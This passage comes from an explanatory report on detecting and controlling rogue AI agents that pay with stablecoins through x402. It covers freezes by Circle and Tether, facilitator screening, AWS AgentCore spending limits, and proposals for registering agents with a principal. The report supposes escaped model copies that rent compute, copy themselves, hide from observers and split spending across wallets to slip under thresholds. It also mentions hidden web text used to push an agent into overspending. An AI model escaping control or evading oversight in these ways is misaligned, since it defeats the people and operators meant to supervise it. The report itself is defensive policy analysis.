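If each rogue agent had a 10% chance of being noticed in a year, a year with no sightings would be good evidence that there were not 50 of them. If the chance were 0.1%, a year with no sightings would be likely even with 50 at large. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would differ greatly between the florist's overspending agent and an escaped copy whose bills somebody else pays.

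The formula also assumes that agents succeed or fail at hiding independently. Copies of one model would probably make similar choices, so if one avoided x402, most of the others might too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* raises a related concern about agents in general, which is that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways. If a whole population used or avoided these systems together, 50 agents could provide little more information than one.

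Marino and Juels note that observers may see harm on a blockchain without realising that an agent caused it, which would make it hard to know how common such harm is and how much effort to spend on it. A rogue agent that only trades and pays its bills might cause no visible harm for a long time, so there would be nothing to investigate.

Sightings could even become rarer as the danger grew. If newer models were better at choosing sellers and avoiding mistakes, some agents would move from the careless group to the careful one, and the number of sightings would fall. It would also fall if developers got better at keeping agents under control, and an observer could not tell from payment records alone which of these had happened.

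## What could operators do with what they see?

An operator that noticed a suspicious agent could usually act against it. But each operator controls only one thing the agent uses, such as its tokens, card number or signing key, and the agent may be able to replace it and carry on.

| Operator | What it can do | Public record of use | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Block an address, so that its tokens cannot move | Circle blocked 16 business wallets in March 2026 | Tokens at other addresses |
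| Facilitator | Refuse to verify or settle a payment | Coinbase and Figment publish refusal codes but not cases | All its money |
| Wallet host | Refuse to sign a transfer | Developers can set limits, but there seem to be no public cases of a host stopping a rogue agent | Money held elsewhere |
| Card network or issuing bank | Withdraw an agentic token | Apparently none involving a rogue agent | Other cards and wallets |
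| Registry | Remove an agent's public key | Apparently none involving a rogue agent | The ability to visit sites without signing |

### Freezing a wallet

Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC on every blockchain where it issues the token. Under its access denial policy, Circle does this only to protect the security of the USDC network or to obey a law or legal order. But Circle's terms for USDC users are broader, as CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) points out. They let Circle block any address it decides may be connected with illegal activity, though it has no duty to find out where anyone's USDC came from.

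Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* reports that Circle has blocked about 372 addresses since launching USDC. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, has blocked more than 2,500. The law firm EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* adds that Tether sometimes acts on its own analysis of blockchain data, without a request from the police. A rogue agent that held Tether's token could therefore lose its money before any court was involved.

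Circle can act quickly when it has an order. On 23 March 2026, it blocked 16 Ethereum addresses at once without notifying the businesses that owned them, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026). One address was a contract that thousands of people used to move USDC between two blockchains, and their withdrawals to Ethereum stopped working. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* traces the action to a sealed civil case in New York. ZachXBT, a blockchain investigator, said the businesses had no apparent connection with each other.

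Circle seems slower to freeze funds when it has not received an order. ZachXBT lists 15 cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million, in which he thinks Circle should have acted sooner. The largest that CryptoSlate describes is the theft from the cryptocurrency platform Drift, in which more than $280 million in USDC moved in over 100 transactions in about six hours. If Circle did not quickly freeze funds after a theft of that size, it is unlikely to do so for an agent that pays $16 an hour for chips.

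Freezing is also imprecise when many people's money sits at one address, because Circle can block an address but not individual tokens. *Circle Blacklists Zama cUSDC After Court Order Freezes Ethereum Funds* (Islam, 2026) describes a contract that pooled deposits to keep individual balances private. A judge issued a temporary order on 29 May 2026, and Circle blocked the contract the next day, freezing about 12.6 million USDC belonging to all its depositors. x402's batch settlement also puts buyers' deposits into escrow. If many buyers shared one escrow contract, Circle could not freeze a rogue agent's deposit there without freezing everyone else's.

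A freeze hurts an agent with savings much more than one that spends money as it arrives. The escaped copy that rents eight chips spends $384 a day. If it held one day's rent when Circle blocked its wallet, it would lose at most $384, and it could create another wallet immediately. Losing the old address would matter more if customers used it to pay the agent.

A freeze may not help a victim much either. Suppose the florist's stray agent sent her USDC to a fraudster and Circle froze the fraudster's wallet. According to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, Circle told a Wisconsin court that it could not cancel frozen tokens and issue replacements to the police, though Tether is known to do this.

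### Refusing a payment or a signature

Coinbase calls its facilitator's screening of wallet addresses "Know Your Transaction" (KYT), by analogy with KYC. Coinbase's *Verify a payment* lists more than 30 possible reasons for refusal under the first version of x402. Two are for a payer's or recipient's address that failed KYT, and the rest are for technical faults or insufficient funds. Figment, which runs another facilitator, also has a code for a sanctioned address, and Figment refuses payments when its screening service is down.

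If a facilitator refuses a payment, the agent keeps its money, because facilitators never hold funds. Cloudflare describes the facilitator as optional, and Coinbase acknowledges that sellers can verify and settle payments themselves. A refused agent could therefore try a seller that uses another facilitator or none.

A wallet host has firmer control over the wallets it manages, since a transfer cannot happen without its signature. Coinbase lets a developer write a single rule that covers every wallet in a project, including existing ones, and it refuses any transfer that matches none of the developer's rules. A developer who discovered that an agent had been creating wallets for copies of itself inside the project could block transfers from all those wallets with one change. But this requires a developer who is paying attention, and a released agent does not have one.

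Removing a public key from a registry would affect every agent that shares the key. Withdrawing an agentic token would suit the florist's case better, because it affects only one agent's purchases with one card.

### How AgentCore Payments works

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. AWS added payments as a preview on 7 May 2026 (AWS, *Agents that transact*, 2026) and released them fully on 18 August (AWS, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). It is a useful case because the company that runs the agent can also limit and record what the agent spends.

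Suppose a developer builds the florist's rose-buying agent on AgentCore. A purchase would go like this:

1. The florist puts money into a wallet from Coinbase or from Privy, a wallet company owned by Stripe. She then separately gives the agent permission to spend it. She does both on the wallet provider's own site, which the agent cannot reach.
2. The developer's software opens a payment session with a spending limit and an expiry time. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a limit of $100 and lasts 60 minutes.
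3. The agent asks for a rose price and receives a 402 reply. AgentCore compares the price with what remains in the session's budget.
4. If the price fits, AgentCore obtains a token that works for this one operation and uses it to ask the wallet provider to sign the payment.
5. AgentCore records the result, whether the payment succeeded or not.

Ordinary software checks the budget in the third step. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that hidden text in a web page might trick the model into trying to spend more, but cannot change a limit that the model does not control. AWS also separates the permission to set budgets from the permission to make payments, so a stray agent with only the payment permission could not raise its own limit.

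But the limit applies to only one session, and developers may leave it out. If the developer's software opened a new $100 session every hour, the florist's agent could spend $2,400 a day without exceeding a limit. The florist would need a separate limit on the wallet, or someone would have to watch total spending.

AWS leaves sanctions screening to Coinbase. Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* specifies that Coinbase's facilitator verifies and settles every x402 payment an agent makes through the Coinbase connection, so know-your-transaction (KYT) screening applies to all of them. That arrangement does not cover payments from Privy wallets. AWS never handles the money, which moves from the user's wallet to the seller through the wallet provider's systems.

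### What is the monitoring designed to find?

AgentCore's logs contain much more than a facilitator's records. They show each attempted payment on the same timeline as the agent's model calls and tool use, so a developer who saw a strange purchase could check what the agent had been doing just before it. The developer can also set alarms for fast spending or a high error rate and count refusals by reason, such as an exhausted budget or an expired credential.

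AWS designed these controls for five problems: runaway spending, spending without the user's consent, stolen keys, exposed card details and missing audit records. It defines the end user as the human whose money the agent spends and for whom it acts, so in all five cases AWS assumes that the agent has a principal. The controls suit a stray agent well. If the florist's agent began buying the same rose price every second, the developer could receive an alarm within minutes and stop the agent.

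The same logs would be less useful for dealing with a released agent. The hobbyist could be both the developer and the end user of the poem-selling agent, in which case the alarms would go to an inbox that nobody reads. An escaped copy that used a stolen AWS account would leave records in the logs of the account's rightful owner, who might eventually notice. AWS runs the machines and would be well placed to search across its customers for agents that nobody is supervising, but its announcements do not describe any such search.

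Operators' published rules have the same gap. Circle's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars people under sanctions and prohibits crime, fraud, market manipulation, unauthorized access to computer networks, and services that hide where money came from. It does not mention AI agents. An agent that broke into a company's network and then paid for something in USDC would violate the policy, but the hobbyist's agent could sell poems for years without violating it. The last clause covers any activity that Circle later publicly declares impermissible, so Circle could add agents without a principal at any time.

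Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* make a user solely responsible for any agent that uses their credentials, including agents that the user's agent creates. This applies even when an agent does something the user never asked for. If an agent on Circle's platform copied itself and those copies made more, Circle could hold one user responsible for all of them. The terms give Circle someone to contact, but that person may no longer be watching, and an agent with a self-custody wallet may never have used the platform.

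*Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) lists grounds for freezing similar to those in Circle's general policy. They include official requests, sanctions, money linked to fraud, theft, laundering or terrorism, and certain technical emergencies. None of these documents lists the lack of a principal as a reason to act. An operator that follows them would stop a rogue agent only if the agent broke some other rule or its money was linked to a violation.

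### Why would an operator question its own growth?

Operators advertise the number of payments they process. Coinbase describes its facilitator as "proven at scale" because it has handled more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that when Coinbase introduced its wallets for agents, it called x402 "battle-tested" because it had handled 50 million transactions. The Paypers' *AWS launches AgentCore payments with Stripe and Coinbase* reports 169 million payments from more than 590,000 buyers.

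Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of x402 payments on Base were fictitious or stayed within linked groups of wallets. An operator that investigated and removed such traffic would have to publish a much smaller payment count. At Coinbase's rate of $0.001 per transaction, 100 million transactions would bring in at most $100,000, so the traffic is probably worth more to the company as publicity than as income.

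Operators do have some reason to look for poor-quality services. Coinbase reviews some of the services in its Bazaar catalog by hand and ranks them above the rest. When AgentCore Payments left preview, AWS also narrowed the Bazaar listings it offers to a group selected partly for availability and the quality of their descriptions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. These checks protect buyers from bad sellers. Sellers have much less reason to complain about a buyer whose payments always arrive, even if nobody is responsible for that buyer.

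### Compulsory know your agent (KYA)

A compulsory KYA rule would require operators to link each agent to a verified principal before serving it, so they would check for a principal and could refuse an agent solely because it lacked one. The card programs already bind agents to principals in this way. The rule would mainly affect x402, where a facilitator currently accepts a payment from any wallet that passes its screening.

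American stablecoin rules affect what Circle must do with a suspicious wallet once it receives a lawful order, but they would not make a facilitator ask who is responsible for an agent. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires companies that issue stablecoins to be able to freeze tokens when they receive such an order. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, took comments until 1 May 2026 on its proposal for carrying out the Act, according to CryptoSlate.

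Registration alone would do little about the hobbyist's agent, because the hobbyist would have registered it honestly before losing interest, so the rule would also need to require renewal. If a principal had to confirm every 90 days that they were still responsible, an abandoned agent would lose its registration within 90 days, or after 45 days on average if people lost interest at random times. A person could automate the confirmation, so it would have to require something like a fingerprint.

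Many lawful agents would have trouble with such a rule. Self-hosted agents have no company to register them, and some people lack the documents that identity checks usually require. Others may reasonably not want to show a passport so that an agent can make a purchase of a tenth of a cent.

A spending threshold would partly answer this objection. Suppose operators had to identify an agent's principal only when the agent spent more than $1,000 a month. A released agent that spent $1 a day on model access would never reach that threshold, but an escaped copy that rented eight chips would pass it on the third day.

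The copy could avoid the threshold by dividing its 30-day bill of $11,520 among 12 wallets that each spent less than $1,000. A facilitator would see 12 small customers unless it linked the wallets, but the company renting out the chips would see one machine running all month. A threshold would therefore work better if it applied to each of that company's customers instead of to each wallet.

### Checks by sellers of computing power

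Sellers of computing power could ask for identity documents before renting out large machines. They can also close an agent's account and switch off its machine, which stops the agent unless it has a copy elsewhere. A payment facilitator can't do this, so an agent whose payment it refuses keeps running until its rent is due.

Checking identity documents would catch an escaped copy of an AI model that tried to rent chips in its own name, but not one that had found a person to rent them. To catch the second, the seller would need to ask what the chips were for and check whether the customer's use matched the answer. The seller could then question a company that claimed to be rendering cartoons but ran a language model day and night.

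Checking whether anyone answers might be more useful. A host could write to a customer's named contact every few months and ask for a person to reply. The hobbyist's agent would pass a check of its original documents but fail this one once the hobbyist stopped reading email. An agent might answer the email itself, so the host would need a phone call or another check that software could not easily pass.

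This would sometimes cause trouble for ordinary customers, such as a bakery whose website went down because its owner was in hospital. The host could reduce that risk by sending several warnings, limiting the machine before switching it off, and keeping the customer's data for a while. It would still lose some business to hosts that asked fewer questions, so most sellers would probably wait for a law that applied to their competitors too.

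### A field for the principal that hides the name

x402 could also gain a field for the agent's principal. The technical change would be small, because an application can already attach a short code to a payment's blockchain entry. A field that an agent fills in for itself would prove nothing, however. An escaped copy of the travel agency's booking assistant could simply enter the agency's name. Someone whom the seller trusted would have to sign the statement.

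The greater difficulty is privacy, because x402 payments normally settle on a public ledger. If the field contained the florist's name, her competitors could read what she paid every supplier, and she could never remove the record. Replacing her name with a permanent code would not protect her for long, because anyone could group her payments by that code, and any supplier who knew the code was hers could link them all to her.

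Single-use codes would be safer. A registry would check the florist's identity once and give her agent a supply of signed codes, one for each payment. A seller could confirm that the registry had issued a code, and so that the agent had a registered principal, without learning who she was or whether two codes came from the same person. If an agent caused harm, a court could order the registry to look up the name linked to the code it used. Hadfield and colleagues propose a similar scheme, a license plate for agents.

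The registry could misuse this system, because it would know which codes it had given to the florist and could search the public ledger for them. A cryptographic method called a group signature can prevent this. The florist's agent signs each payment as a member of a group. Anyone can check that some member signed it, but only someone with an opening key can find out which one. The designers can split that key between two organizations, so that the registry could not identify the florist unless, for example, an independent review body agreed.

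This would protect privacy and preserve accountability, but it would slow investigations. It would also make freezing more precise. In the Zama case, one frozen address held every depositor's money. If each payment carried a hidden link to a principal, investigators could identify one customer in a shared pool, though Circle would still need software that could freeze only that customer's share.

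The codes could also help with abandoned agents. If the registry issued only a week's supply at a time and required the florist's fingerprint for each new batch, her agent could not keep making registered payments for long after she stopped checking on it.

### Who would decide which agents may pay?

All these proposals would give more power to companies that already have a lot of it. Coinbase can manage an agent's wallet, process its payment and list the service it is buying. If Coinbase also decided which principals were acceptable, a business it rejected might have trouble running an agent at all. This kind of power can go wrong, as it did when Circle froze 16 wallets in a secret court case. The owners had no warning, and ZachXBT said the owners had received no explanation.

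Regulators could require operators to give notice, explain their decisions and hear appeals. They could also require each operator to publish how many agents it refused and how many refusals it later reversed, which would make careless screening easier to spot. Several competing registries would reduce the power of any one company. But a rogue agent, or a person helping one, could then choose the registry with the weakest checks, so the registries would need a common minimum standard.

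Strict checks could also make rogue agents harder to observe. If every facilitator required a verified principal, an agent without one could pay sellers directly in USDC, and facilitators would have no record of its purchases. This is a serious objection to checking only at the facilitator. It applies less to checks by sellers of computing power, because the agent still needs somewhere to run.

An operator can act on a suspicious payment without refusing it. A refusal shows an agent that something about its wallet or registration has attracted attention. Banks often face the same problem with suspicious customers, and in the United States they must report their suspicions to the authorities without telling the customer. Similarly, if a facilitator noticed an unexplained wallet paying $16 every hour, it could let the payments continue for a few days while it asked the chip seller who the customer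 was and whether anyone there had ever spoken to a person on the customer's side.
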